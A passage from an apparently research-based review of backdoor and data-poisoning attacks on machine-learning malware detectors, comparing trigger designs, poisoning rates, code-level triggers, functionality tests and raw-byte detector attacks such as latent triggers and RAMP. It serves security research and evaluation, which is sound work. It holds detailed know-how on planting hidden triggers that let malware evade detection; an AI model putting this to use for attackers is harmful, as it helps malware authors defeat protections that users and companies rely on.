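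In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly altering harmless files to look malicious and submitting them to VirusTotal, so that rival products would flag the genuine versions. Kaspersky denied it. The alleged aim was to cause false alarms by getting harmless software mislabeled, whereas a clean-label backdoor depends on correct labels and makes a detector miss malware. Even if the allegation were true, it would show only that companies act on files from a shared feed, not that anyone had planted a hidden trigger in a model.

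### The search for a real backdoor

All the malware backdoors described so far were in models that researchers had trained themselves. Raff and colleagues looked for real cases of poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge of the target. They searched the ATLAS case studies and well-known papers that claimed to describe practical attacks, and found no such cases.

ATLAS separates incidents from exercises, in which researchers demonstrate an attack. Its July 2026 edition lists the Kaspersky case as an exercise. Another exercise did involve backdoors in products. Researchers identified 54 Android apps whose neural networks were vulnerable to an attack that inserts the backdoor directly into the finished model, so the attacker does not need to get files into anyone's training data. The catalogue's clearest example of real poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive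 language from Twitter users in 2016.

The ATLAS exercise most similar to the malware scenario concerns large datasets that are lists of web addresses. Some addresses belong to expired domains, so a stranger can buy the domain and replace the content before the next person downloads it. Researchers found enough domains for sale to poison ten popular datasets. This supports the idea that outsiders can reach training data without breaking into a company, but the datasets did not contain malware.

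The count of published cases is also incomplete. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) used a questionnaire to estimate how many incidents the media had never reported. Grosse and colleagues mention that earlier research had found reports of poisoning in practice, but they do not link those reports to malware classifiers.

A company could have a backdoor in its detector and not recognize it, because malware that uses the trigger to get through looks like ordinary evasion. To tell the difference, the company would have to identify the suspicious training files, retrain the model without them and check whether the new version detects the malware. An outsider who has only the finished product cannot do this.

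## How much of the attack survives when the trigger becomes code

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Jigsaw Puzzle* compares a backdoor design on feature vectors with the same design built from working code, using the same 149,534 Android apps, classifier and amount of poison. Averaged over ten malware families, the attack succeeded almost as often with code (89.9%) as with vectors (90.3%). Results varied widely between families, however. The success rate was 27 percentage points lower with code for one family and 26 points higher for another. In four families, a backdoor designed to hide only one author's malware hid nearly all malware.

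### A trigger for one family

Yang and colleagues observe that malware authors have little reason to protect other people's malware. A backdoor that works for every malicious app changes the model more than any one author needs, and the researchers expected a narrower backdoor to be harder for defenders to notice. Apps in a malware family usually have a lot in common. In all ten families, two apps from the same family were closer in feature space, on average, than one app from the family and one from outside it, although for some families the difference was small. The researchers designed the trigger to complete a pattern that apps in the protected family already partly contain.

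With 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, the attacker wants the backdoored model $F_b$ to satisfy

$$F_b(X_T)=0, \qquad F_b(X_R)=1, \qquad F_b(X_B)=0,$$

where $X_T$ is malware from the protected family, $X_R$ is malware from all other families and $X_B$ is benign software, all with the trigger added. The second condition makes the backdoor selective. A universal backdoor like that of Severi and colleagues aims for 0 on all triggered malware.

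The best trigger depends on the poisoned model, which in turn depends on the trigger, so the algorithm alternates between adjusting the trigger to suit a local copy of the model and retraining the copy on apps with the new trigger. It also favours small triggers. The attacker then discards the copy and submits benign apps that carry the finished trigger.

The apps come from AndroZoo and date from January 2015 to October 2016. The researchers labeled an app benign if no scanner on VirusTotal flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and they discarded apps flagged by one to three. The classifier is a small neural network that uses 10,000 Drebin-style features. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 benign apps.

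The attack has two success rates, each the share of triggered malicious apps that the model classifies as benign. The attacker wants this share to be high for the protected family and low for other families.

### Building the trigger from benign apps

To turn a trigger into code, Yang and colleagues extended the tool from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The tool copies working pieces of code from benign apps into others. The original version handled two types of feature, and the extended version handles all the types that Drebin records.

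Even so, the researchers found usable code for only 2,171 of the 10,000 features. They blame limitations of the program-analysis software they used and expect more engineering to raise the number. An attacker still has far more features to choose from than the 17 that Severi and colleagues could set in Windows programs. Collecting the code took about six days on a server, but an attacker would have to do it only once and could then assemble a trigger in minutes.

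Inserting code also adds side-effect features $\eta$, so the final trigger is $m+\eta$ rather than the intended $m$. *Jigsaw Puzzle* gives numbers for one family, Mobisec, where the intended trigger had 7 features and the code for them added another 24. The search had therefore not selected more than three quarters of the 31 features in the final trigger. This is a large addition, since the average app in this collection has only about 50 of the 10,000 features.

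The Mobisec trigger in the vector experiment had 20 features, and the code version is not a direct translation of it. The search for the code version considered only features with matching code, so the two triggers being compared differ in the features the attacker chose as well as in their side effects.

It is also unclear how the researchers obtained the feature vectors for the code experiment. They may have extracted features again from every altered app, or added the final trigger and its side effects to the existing vectors. The second seems more likely, because measuring the effect on other families involves thousands of malicious apps for each trigger. Both methods should give similar results if the code causes the same side effects in every app, which is more plausible for features that record only presence or absence. The researchers did run altered malware in Android emulators to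 check that it worked.

### Results for ten families

The table compares the two versions at 0.1% poisoning. Trigger sizes for the code version include side effects.

| Family | Apps | Trigger size, vectors | Trigger size, code | Success on the family, vectors | Success on the family, code | Success on other malware, vectors | Success on other malware, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 20 | 6 | 97.7% | 88.2% | 18.3% | 3.6% |
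| Mobisec | 48 | 20 | 31 | 97.9% | 92.5% | 23.4% | 13.3% |
| Adwo | 60 | 34 | 147 | 81.0% | 97.0% | 28.2% | 90.8% |
| Youmi | 65 | 26 | 98 | 80.0% | 92.6% | 47.6% | 87.5% |
| Cussul | 117 | 23 | 66 | 91.6% | 88.9% | 66.3% | 62.8% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 23 | 53 | 95.4% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 41.8% |
| Anydown | 188 | 17 | 32 | 95.9% | 69.3% | 14.0% | 28.5% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 18 | 6 | 92.7% | 79.1% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
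| Airpush | 1,021 | 47 | 80 | 74.2% | 100.0% | 12.3% | 99.2% |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 27 | 73 | 96.8% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 91.9% |

The main text of *Jigsaw Puzzle* focuses on Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect, where the attack lost 5, 14 and 3 percentage points when the trigger became code. Results for the other seven families are in an appendix and vary much more. Yang and colleagues consider the code attack successful and selective in six of the ten families, and comparable in performance to the vector version. That judgment is hard to accept for Anydown, where the attack lost almost 27 points and the trigger's effect on other malware doubled. Plankton and Mobisec have so few apps that their losses amount to only about three apps each.

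For the Adwo, Youmi, Airpush and Kuguo families, the code version of the trigger hid more of the family than the vector version did, but it also hid between 88% and 99% of other malware. That would suit an attacker who only wants to get past the classifier, but not one who wants a narrow backdoor that leaves few traces in the model.

### Losses from the smaller choice of features

Separating the effect of having fewer features to choose from and the effect of the side effects would require a third experiment, with triggers restricted to the 2,171 features but no side effects. The researchers do not report such an experiment, but the trigger sizes provide some clues.

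The code triggers for Plankton and Leadbolt had only six features each in total, down from 20 and 18, so side effects can hardly explain the weaker results. A preprint of *Jigsaw Puzzle* attributes Leadbolt's weaker result to the smaller trigger, which lost the original features that had no matching code.

Another of the researchers' experiments supports this explanation. When they gave the attacker only part of the training data, the search happened to produce very small triggers for Leadbolt. On feature vectors, a six-feature trigger succeeded 75% of the time and a four-feature trigger 78%. The six-feature code trigger succeeded 79% of the time. Small triggers for this family seem to work about equally well whether or not they are made of code, so most of Leadbolt's loss probably comes from having fewer features to choose from.

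### Side effects can help the attacker

Tencentprotect's trigger grew from 23 features to 53, which the preprint attributes to side effects, but the success rate fell by only three points. In other families, extra features seem to have made the attack both stronger and less selective.

The four families that lost their selectivity have the largest code triggers, from 73 to 147 features. A likely explanation is that the model learns to treat all the inserted features, including the side effects, as evidence of benign software, because the inserted code comes from benign apps and every poisoned app that contains it has a benign label. If there are enough of these features, they outweigh the malicious features of almost any app, whether or not it belongs to the protected family.

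Airpush fits this explanation well. Yang and colleagues found that the Airpush apps that the vector attack failed to hide usually had many malicious features, which a 47-feature trigger may have been too small to outweigh. The code trigger had 80 features and hid every Airpush app and 99% of other malware.

The best evidence comes from repeating the search for Adwo and Youmi with a penalty for features that bring many side effects. For Adwo, the success rate fell from 91% to 59% on other malware and from 97% to 87% on the protected family. For Youmi, it fell from 88% to 55% on other malware and from 93% to 73% on the protected family. This suggests that the side effects had been raising both rates. Reducing them restored some of the attack's selectivity, but for both families it remained less selective than the vector version.

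Such gains are possible because the vector search in *Jigsaw Puzzle* optimized for a small trigger that did not affect other malware, rather than for the strongest trigger. The side effects of turning that trigger into code can therefore easily raise its success rate.

Some of the additional success may also be evasion. The success rates leave out malware that the clean model already misses without a trigger, but the paper does not report how the clean model classifies malware with the code trigger added. In a separate test of a defence, the researchers searched for features that would make clean versions of the classifier label samples as benign. Adding 21 such features worked more than 99% of the time. Side effects are not selected this way, but 73 to 147 features copied from benign apps might still fool a clean model fairly often, so we cannot tell from the high figures for the four families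 how much the poison contributed.

### Rerunning the universal attack

Yang and colleagues also ran the greedy attack of Severi and colleagues on their Android apps, using the original attack code. As in the original Android experiment, the attack could only add hardware requirements and permissions to an app's manifest, which left 309 features to choose from.

| Poisoning rate | Trigger size | Success on all malware |
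|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 33.7% |
| 4% | 30 | 52.7% |
| 4% | 80 | 89.1% |

Using 40 times as much poison with a trigger of the same size added 19 points, and enlarging the trigger then added another 36. The researchers repeated the attack on Windows feature vectors from EMBER, using the 17 editable features and a tree model, and it succeeded 82.7% of the time at 4% poisoning. Severi and colleagues' greedy attack on the same features left the tree model detecting 83% of triggered malware at 1% poisoning, so the extra poison seems to make a large difference on Windows.

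At 0.1% poisoning, the selective attack with code succeeded on 69% to 100% of the protected family's apps, while the universal attack succeeded on 33.7% of all malware. These figures are not directly comparable, because the universal attack has to work across 400 families, whereas the selective attack's trigger can be adapted to features that one family's apps share. The selective attack also had seven times as many features to choose from, and some of its triggers were much larger.

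For the four families where the attack lost its selectivity, the triggers worked on malware in general, so they can be compared more closely with the universal attack. With about 100 poisoned apps, these triggers hid 88% to 99% of the malware outside the protected family, while the universal attack needed about 4,000 poisoned apps and 80 features to hide 89% of all malware. Tailoring the trigger to a family cannot explain this difference, since the triggers worked almost as well on other families. The larger choice of features, the larger triggers and plain evasion are all possible explanations, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

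### Attackers with less data or the wrong model

In the main experiments, the attacker has the full training set and uses the same type of model as the defender. Yang and colleagues relaxed these assumptions for three families. The table shows the attack's success on the protected family, measured on feature vectors in every row but the last. SVM stands for support vector machine.

| What the attacker has | Poisoning rate | Mobisec | Leadbolt | Tencentprotect |
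|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data, same model | 0.1% | 97.9% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| 20% of the data, same model | 0.1% | 92.9% | 77.7% | 90.6% |
| 10% of the data, same model | 0.1% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 49.4% |
| All the data, defender uses an SVM | 0.1% | 92.2% | 20.2% | 12.6% |
| All the data, defender uses an SVM | 0.5% | 100.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| 10% of the data, defender uses an SVM | 0.5% | 98.0% | 31.4% | 94.4% |
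| 30% of the data, defender uses an SVM, trigger made of code | 0.5% | 100.0% | 84.0% | 99.3% |

Mobisec was easy to hide under all these conditions. For the other two families, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect, success depended heavily on the conditions, and using the wrong type of model usually hurt the attacker more than missing data did. When the target was an SVM, 100 poisoned apps were far too few for either family, and the attacker needed about 500. Using a neural network of the wrong size mattered much less, and the attack still succeeded 90% to 99% of the time.

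A hardened SVM, of the kind that Pierazzi and colleagues had attacked, was the most resistant target. At 0.1% poisoning, the attack hid between 13% and 61% of each family. Hiding at least 88% of all three families required 5% poisoning, or about 5,000 apps, and at that rate the triggers also hid between 62% and 72% of other malware. The hardened model was less accurate on ordinary apps, though.

The code version was hard to get working with 10% of the data, so the researchers gave the attacker 30%. The success rates in the last row are at least as high as those for vectors, but the attack was selective only for Leadbolt. The Mobisec and Tencentprotect triggers hid 81% and 85% of other malware. As in the main experiment, moving the trigger to code reduced selectivity more than success.

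Another group, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), reproduced the vector version for the Kuguo family in *PBP*, a study of how to remove backdoors from trained models. They used a collection of the same size and composition. The attack succeeded 82.9% of the time at 0.5% poisoning and 99.9% at 1%, whereas the original experiment reported 96.8% for Kuguo at 0.1%. The reproduction confirms that the backdoor works, but the very low poisoning rate in the original may not be enough in other set-ups. They did not reproduce the code version.

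### Families that were hard to protect

The researchers also tried the vector attack on the 13 largest families, which account for 80% of the malware in the collection. They judged it reasonably successful in eight. It hid only 59% of Artemis and 67% of Genpua. For Dowgin, Smspay and Deng, it hid at least 90% of each family but also over 80% of other malware. The triggers for Smspay and Deng had only 23 and 19 features, so even a small trigger with no side effects can fail to be selective.

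One cause is overlap between families. The features common in Cussul and Tencentprotect are also common in other malware, perhaps because malware authors reuse each other's code. A simple statistical model had much more difficulty distinguishing these two families from the rest than distinguishing Mobisec and Leadbolt. If a family has few distinctive features, there is no distinctive pattern for a trigger to complete. Tuning the search to an individual family sometimes helped. For Airpush, it raised the attack's success rate on vectors from 74% to 91%, but it also raised the success rate on other malware from 12% to 42%.

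The attack's success also depends a little on whether the defender already knows the family. The main experiments appear to keep the protected family out of the defender's training data, as if it were new. When the researchers added about two thirds of the family's apps, correctly labelled as malicious and without the trigger, success on vectors fell from 93% to 88% for Leadbolt and from 95% to 89% for Tencentprotect. Mobisec showed no loss. A malware author could therefore still use the attack when antivirus companies already know their older malware, at least if none of the known samples contains the trigger.

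The researchers also tested the attack on newer malware, which appeared between 2017 and 2020, without retraining the classifier. The attack's success rate ranged from 48% for Adwo to 89% for Airpush across the eight families with recent samples.

### Beyond one Android collection

The paired results come from one collection of Android apps and one neural network. Yang and colleagues split the apps at random into training and test sets to measure the backdoor without the effect of changes in software over time. For ethical reasons, they did not try to poison any product in use.

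*Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a survey of malware detection, notes that the study covers only Android malware and uses the same search settings for every family, limitations that Yang and colleagues also acknowledge. Better settings for each family might improve the attack, as they did for Airpush, so an attacker may be able to do better than the weakest results in the table.

For Windows, the researchers tested only feature vectors, because building a tool to collect and insert code would have taken much more work. They used BODMAS, a dataset of about 134,000 programs with 2,381 features each, and again chose ten families. Success on the protected family ranged from 77% to 100%, but for four families the trigger also hid more than 80% of other malware until the researchers adjusted the search. The triggers had between 3 and 381 features, and the search could use any feature in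 the vector. The largest trigger changed 16% of the vector, and the experiment does not show that a working Windows program could contain it.

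## Whether the altered programs still run and keep their labels

A file that crashes when opened still counts towards an attack success rate if its features look benign. Few backdoor studies have tested whether altered malware still does what it did before, or whether antivirus scanners still label altered benign files as benign. Those that did tested a few hundred files at most.

### What researchers mean by "functional"

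*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey of evasion research, distinguishes between whether an altered file keeps a valid format, whether it still runs and whether it is still malicious. A file can have a valid format but crash immediately, or run normally but no longer do any damage. On Android, researchers must rebuild and install the altered app before they can run a smoke test, a quick check that the app starts.

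Stronger tests use a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. Some researchers only check whether the sandbox judges the file malicious, while others compare its records from before and after the alteration. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) used a very strict comparison, in which altered malware had to make the same system calls as the original, in the same order and with the same results, apart from calls the researchers had added. All 18,000 altered programs passed. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) used a looser standard, under which a file passed if at least two features of its behaviour matched the control reports.

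Comparing the behaviour of original and altered programs can also mislead, because the same program may behave differently from one run to the next. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each original and each altered file five times. It found that behaviour was preserved in 89% of cases and suggested that some of the remaining differences were due to chance. Malware may also detect the sandbox, so the 2023 study tested its alterations on benign programs.

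Some malware doesn't work even before anyone alters it. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) excluded more than 90% of its original samples for this reason. A researcher who didn't also test the unaltered files would blame the alteration for all of those failures.

*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) concluded that most attacks still failed to preserve what a file does, and that running every altered file in a sandbox was unrealistic. The effort these tests require helps explain why backdoor research uses small samples.

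### The sandbox test on Windows

Severi and colleagues picked 100 benign and 100 malicious Windows programs at random. They tried to add two triggers to each program separately, one designed for the tree model and one for the neural network. A sandbox then ran each file for up to 120 seconds and gave a verdict based on both static analysis and observed behaviour. The table shows the results for the malware. For the tree model's trigger, the paper gives 47 working files and a rate of 61%, and the other two counts in that column follow from those figures.

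| Outcome for 100 malicious files | No trigger | Tree model's trigger | Neural network's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool could not add the trigger | – | 23 | 33 |
| The sandbox judged the file benign | 7 | 30 | 23 |
| The sandbox judged the file malicious | 93 | 47 | 44 |

Severi and colleagues report that altered malware kept its malicious function in 47 of 77 files (61%) with one trigger and 44 of 67 (66%) with the other. These counts exclude files that the tool could not alter. With samples this small, each rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the difference between the triggers could be due to chance. When the researchers include the failed alterations, they estimate that an attacker could use up to 47% of the malware.

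A sandbox verdict is an indirect measure of whether malware works. The sandbox may classify a broken file as malicious because of its static features, or a working file as benign because the malicious activity starts after two minutes or the malware detects the sandbox. Seven of the 100 unaltered files received a benign verdict, so even a perfect alteration would probably have scored about 93%. As a share of that 93%, the rates are roughly 66% and 71%.

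The benign programs did better. The tool added the tree model's trigger to 75 of them, and the sandbox labelled every successfully altered program benign, whichever trigger it carried. The researchers therefore estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of benign files. But the test can't show that those programs still ran properly, because a benign program that crashes does nothing malicious and would also be labelled benign. The 75% is evidence only about labels and how many programs the trigger fits. To find out whether the programs still worked, the researchers would have had to compare their behaviour before and after the alteration.

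### Counting unusable malware as a failure

The effect on a headline success rate is easy to calculate if the measurements are independent. Let $a$ be the share of malware that can take the trigger, $w$ the share of altered files that still work, and $s$ the share of those that the backdoored model calls benign. The share of malware that both works and escapes detection is

$$a \times w \times s.$$

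Suppose that an experiment on feature vectors gives an attack success rate of 85%, and that the clean model detects all of a set of 100 malicious files. If the tool can alter 77 of the files and 47 of those still work, about 40 files (85% of 47) will work and get past the classifier, which is a success rate of about 40% for the full set.

The 85% in this example is invented, and the independence is an assumption. The number of files that both work and escape detection could be as low as 32, if all 15 vectors that failed to fool the model belonged to working files, or as high as 47, if none did. An experimenter could find the actual number by recording both results for each file, but Severi and colleagues report their sandbox and classifier results separately.

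The 40% figure is fairer than 85% for judging the claim that a single trigger can hide almost any malware, because more than half of the existing malware could not use the trigger. The average matters much less to an attacker with one malicious program, who can run the altered program privately before releasing it and try another version if it fails.

### The emulator check on Android

*Jigsaw Puzzle* describes its testing in a single sentence, which says the researchers verified the altered apps by running the malware in Android emulators (programs that imitate a phone). It does not report how many apps they ran, for how long, or how many failed. The supplement argues that the alterations preserve behaviour by design, because the code copied from benign apps never runs.

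*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt both the design argument and this kind of check. It reviews ten earlier methods for disguising Android malware by altering real apps. None of the ten studies compared the system functions an app called before and after the alteration, and none released the code for its functionality test. Many relied on installing or starting a few apps, often by hand. Malicious code frequently runs in the background, so an app can still open normally after losing it.

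Their own test runs the original and the altered app on a real phone for four minutes each, with the same sequence of taps. They chose a phone because some malware recognises emulators. An altered app passes if it has no fatal errors, does not run the added code, and still calls the security-related functions that the original called.

Scano and colleagues applied the test to their own method and three others. Pierazzi and colleagues' tool copies code from benign apps, and AdvDroidZero (2023) also copies code. ADE, an attack from 2020, makes smaller edits. Scano and colleagues could not get ADE to produce any apps, so they tested apps that its creators had released.

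| Method | Passed the smoke test | Ran without fatal errors | Also kept the original calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same tool after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same tool after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
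| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The smoke test overstated success most clearly for the tool with one repair. All 100 apps installed, but none of the 50 that the researchers then tried would run. Android checks an app's code as it loads, so malformed code can stop an app from starting even if that code would never run. Showing that added code never runs is therefore not enough to show that it is harmless.

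The "4 of 4" in the first row also flatters the tool, because it managed to build only four apps out of 100 when attacking the Drebin classifier, and none when attacking the hardened version. (For the twice-repaired tool, the paper's text gives 38 working apps where its table gives 32.)

Broken apps make a large difference to the success rates. AdvDroidZero fooled the Drebin classifier with 84% of apps, but Scano and colleagues put the figure at 48% after allowing for apps that no longer worked. The rate for their own method drops only from 94% to 86%. They criticize earlier evidence and tools, but conclude that attacks with working apps are possible and effective on a large scale.

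The comparison favors their method because they designed both it and the test, and they designed the method with the other tools' faults in mind. They also left out apps protected by packing and chose apps suited to their phone's version of Android. Still, their account of the four failures is reassuring. Two of the apps also broke when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them unchanged, and in the other two the monitoring software could not record all the calls. The high pass rate also suggests that random differences between runs caused few of the failures in the other rows.

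### Which criticisms apply to backdoors

In DroidBreaker, Scano and colleagues tested evasion rather than backdoors. Their results are relevant because Yang and colleagues built the code version of *Jigsaw Puzzle* by extending Pierazzi and colleagues' tool, which performed badly in its released form. The extended tool may have the same faults, or Yang and colleagues may have fixed them. They got malware to run in emulators, so the start-up crashes cannot have affected every app. Scano and colleagues found the original tool very sensitive to the versions of the Android software used with it, which could explain why one group succeeded and another failed.

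The criticism of weak testing applies whatever the state of the tool. Running apps in an emulator without counting how many work or comparing them with the originals is the kind of evidence that proved unreliable in the table above. It shows that some triggered malware can run, but not how much of it does or whether it still performs its malicious functions.

The original tool predicts the side-effect features of a piece of code before inserting it, but misses others that arrive with the code's dependencies. On average, it predicted 5.0 changed features for apps aimed at Drebin, while the finished apps had 20.7. For the hardened classifier, the figures were 13.3 and 26.6. Yang and colleagues also work out side effects when they collect the code. If their count also misses features, and if they added the predicted features to existing vectors instead of extracting features from the altered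 apps, then the real triggers are larger than the published ones. The extra features could change the success rates by making the attack stronger but less selective, as with the side effects already counted.

Other criticisms apply only in part. In evasion, every broken app is a failed attack, because each app is malware that the attacker wants to use. In a backdoor attack, most of the altered files are benign programs, and the attacker can replace any that break, or use them anyway if the company can still extract their features. Yang and colleagues discarded 396 apps from their dataset because feature extraction failed. The attacker also uses one trigger many times, so copied code that crashes one app may crash thousands, but the attacker can test the code thoroughly beforehand and choose different code if necessary.

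The criticism largely does not apply to the Android experiment of Severi and colleagues, which only added entries to the app's manifest. Scano and colleagues use the same kind of additions and consider them safe because they give the app nothing new to execute. The Windows experiments involve different tools and a different file format, so the Android failure rates are weak evidence about them.

In DroidBreaker, Scano and colleagues reject the requirement that an altered app look ordinary to an analyst, arguing that evasive malware only has to get past the detector. That standard is too low for a backdoor, because other companies' scanners must label a poisoned benign app as benign, and the app may stay in a training set where someone can inspect it later.

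### Whether benign files stay benign

Severi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on labels. Besides using the sandbox, they scanned their altered files with two antivirus products, ESET and Norton, and found that the trigger did not change the label of any benign program. They chose these products because both resemble the scanners that supply labels on platforms such as VirusTotal. Tian and colleagues also scanned altered benign files, at most 100 Windows programs and 100 Android apps.

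Two scanners are a much easier test than the more than 70 on VirusTotal, because several datasets require every scanner to find a benign file clean. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of 70 scanners wrongly flagged 1% of altered benign files, independently of the others. The share of files flagged by at least one would be

$$1-0.99^{70}\approx 51\%,$$

and half of the poison would lose its benign label. A test of 75 files on two such scanners would still have about a 22% chance of producing no alarms at all. Real scanners often agree with one another, which would lower the 51%, but a clean result from two products leaves a lot of room for problems with the rest.

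How much an alarm hurts the attacker depends on how many scanners raise it. Under the labelling rule of Yang and colleagues, an attacker whose poisoned app set off one to three scanners would only lose that app. If four scanners flagged it, the app would enter the training set as malware, and training on it would push the model to associate the trigger with malware, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this by copying code only from benign apps, but they do not report scanning the altered apps.

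Scanner verdicts can change even when a program's behaviour does not. Scano and colleagues took 100 malicious apps and replaced only the digital signature that identifies an app's publisher. The average share of VirusTotal scanners that flagged an app fell from 27% to 22%, and it fell to 13% with their full alterations. This undermines the assumption that a file keeps its label as long as it keeps its function, but the experiment doesn't show how often similar changes would cause false alarms on benign apps.

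These tests also leave out conditions that a real attack might face. Severi and colleagues altered randomly chosen benign programs, not the malware-like ones that gave Utomo and colleagues their highest success rates. The 30-day wait in EMBER2024 gives antivirus companies time to examine a file more closely before it is labeled benign. An attacker who submits thousands of files with the same trigger also gives those companies a pattern to notice. If one of them wrote a signature for that pattern, all the poisoned files could lose their benign labels at once, a risk that a scan of 75 new files on a single day cannot measure.

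## Detectors that read raw bytes

An attacker who targets a raw-byte detector such as MalConv has no inverse feature-mapping problem to solve, because a byte pattern in the program reaches the model unchanged unless it falls in the part of a very long file that is cut off.

The attacker still has to put the pattern where it won't break the program. Windows reads a program's headers to decide which parts of the file to load and where to put them in memory. Xin and colleagues point out that some bytes therefore don't affect what the program does. Examples are the unused gaps between sections and anything added after the end of the program. Researchers first used this space for evasion. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), adding a small number of carefully chosen bytes to the end of malicious files let up to 60% of them evade MalConv.

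A backdoor attacker can use the same space, and a single trigger placed there fits into far more programs than one made of section counts and file sizes. Most of the obstacles that cut Severi and colleagues' list from 2,351 features to 17 do not apply here. The altered benign programs must still keep their labels, though, and the model must learn the trigger, which proved surprisingly difficult when the labels were correct.

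### Fixed patterns of bytes

D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023), in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, believed they were the first to try backdoors on detectors of this kind. They attacked MalConv and AvastNet, another convolutional network that reads bytes. Each network was first trained on 250,000 malicious Windows programs from 2015 to 2017 and 250,000 benign ones. To imitate a product update, the researchers then fine-tuned each network, meaning they continued its training, on about 32,000 malicious programs from 2018 and 32,000 benign ones. The attacker's files went into this update.

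In the dirty-label version, the attacker added a string of random bytes to malware and labelled it benign. With a 175-byte trigger and 30% poisoning, AvastNet missed 90% of 4,000 triggered malicious files and MalConv missed 91%. After a clean update, AvastNet missed 1% of the same malware and MalConv missed 4%. The attack reduced accuracy on ordinary files by 4.4% for AvastNet and 7.4% for MalConv, which a company would probably notice. A more cautious version barely reduced accuracy on ordinary files, and AvastNet still missed 82% of the triggered malware and MalConv 79%. The attacker must control the labels, so D'Onghia and colleagues suggest it could be an employee who manages the training data, or a competitor whose detection engine the product incorporates.

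When the poisoned files kept their correct labels, the attack on MalConv failed. At best, the network missed 8.5% of triggered malware, with 30% poisoning and a 2,000-byte trigger, and it would have missed about 4% of the malware anyway. AvastNet learned the trigger to some extent, missing 39.4% of triggered malware with a 2,000-byte trigger and 5% poisoning. Higher poisoning rates with the same trigger gave lower success rates. Success showed no clear pattern as poisoning increased, so the best figure may be partly due to luck. The researchers also computed an optimal fixed trigger, but it did not work significantly better than random bytes.

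The researchers suspect MalConv's pooling step. It keeps only each filter's strongest response, so a stronger response elsewhere in the file replaces the response to the trigger. Pooling can only be part of the explanation, because MalConv learned the same kind of trigger when the attacker controlled the labels. In malware mislabelled as benign, only the trigger accounts for the label, whereas in a benign program the rest of the file also accounts for it.

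Retraining the networks on a small clean dataset removed the fixed-trigger backdoors, including the ones that a dirty-label attacker had planted.

### Triggers defined inside the network

D'Onghia and colleagues then defined the trigger as a set of unusually strong responses from chosen filters in the network, which they called a "latent trigger". Different bytes can produce the same responses, so the poisoned files need not share any string of bytes.

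This version used correctly labeled poisoned files. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, MalConv missed all 4,000 malicious files that carried the trigger. The paper equates this rate with 32 files in an update of 32,000, although elsewhere it describes an update of about 64,000 files, half of them benign.

The attacker in this experiment knew the network's structure and all its learned weights. The poisoned files were benign programs that the existing detector wrongly flagged as malware. The researchers chose them because a company that wants fewer false alarms is more likely to collect such files, and because training changes a network more when it misclassifies a file. This choice helps the attacker only if the company corrects the labels. If the company trusted its own detector instead, the poisoned files would enter the update as malware and work against the attacker. Poisoned files that the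 detector already classified correctly also led to a perfect backdoor, but the attacker needed slightly more of them.

Success fell sharply when the attacker knew less. An attacker who knew the structure of the network but not its weights or training data had to design the trigger on a substitute network. The best success rate was 32%, with 9% poisoning. An attacker who also had about 20% of the original training data reached 38% with 3% poisoning. A likely reason for the drop is that the trigger consists of the responses of particular filters, and a separately trained network will have different filters.

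The paper equates 3% with 15,000 files and 9% with 45,000, which fits the original training set of 500,000 files but not the update. An attacker without the weights therefore needed hundreds of times as many poisoned files to hide about a third of the malware, a larger disadvantage than the percentages suggest. It is unclear how 45,000 poisoned files would fit into an update with 32,000 benign ones.

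The researchers rely on where they add the bytes to keep programs working. They do not report running the altered files, or scanning the poisoned ones to see whether their labels stayed the same.

### Benign programs made to look like malware

Xin and colleagues used a simple trigger and modified the benign programs instead. Their method, RAMP, adds bytes to a benign program so that the current detector scores it as probable malware, and then adds the trigger. Because the rest of the file now looks like malware to the detector, the trigger becomes the most reliable sign that the file is benign. Other researchers had poisoned benign programs that already resembled malware, but RAMP can create such programs from ordinary software.

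The attacker knows nothing about the network's structure or weights but can submit files before the update and see their exact scores. That is less knowledge than the latent trigger required, but still a lot. The search allows up to 1,000 queries for each program, so 320 poisoned files could take up to 320,000 queries. A product that reports only "malicious" or "clean" would not provide these scores.

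The data consisted of 20,000 malicious Windows programs from SOREL-20M, a public collection, and 20,000 benign ones from Windows itself and a site for portable applications. Four fifths of these files were used for fine-tuning and the rest for testing. The target networks were MalConv and MalConvGCG, a later version that handles much longer files. Both had already been trained on the files described in the EMBER dataset. Poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data required 320 files.

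The researchers also combined RAMP with two existing attacks. One, from *Practical clean-label backdoor attack against static malware detection* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), searches for a single fixed trigger that shifts the classifier's output towards benign for many different files. The other, MalPDT, is a later attack from the same group in which the trigger's bytes vary from file to file. The table gives the attack success rates that Xin and colleagues measured. One version of RAMP puts the extra bytes in unused space, and the other puts them in a gap made for them.

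| Trigger | Detector | Poisoning rate | Trigger alone | RAMP, unused space | RAMP, new gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | MalConv | 1% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 65.4% |
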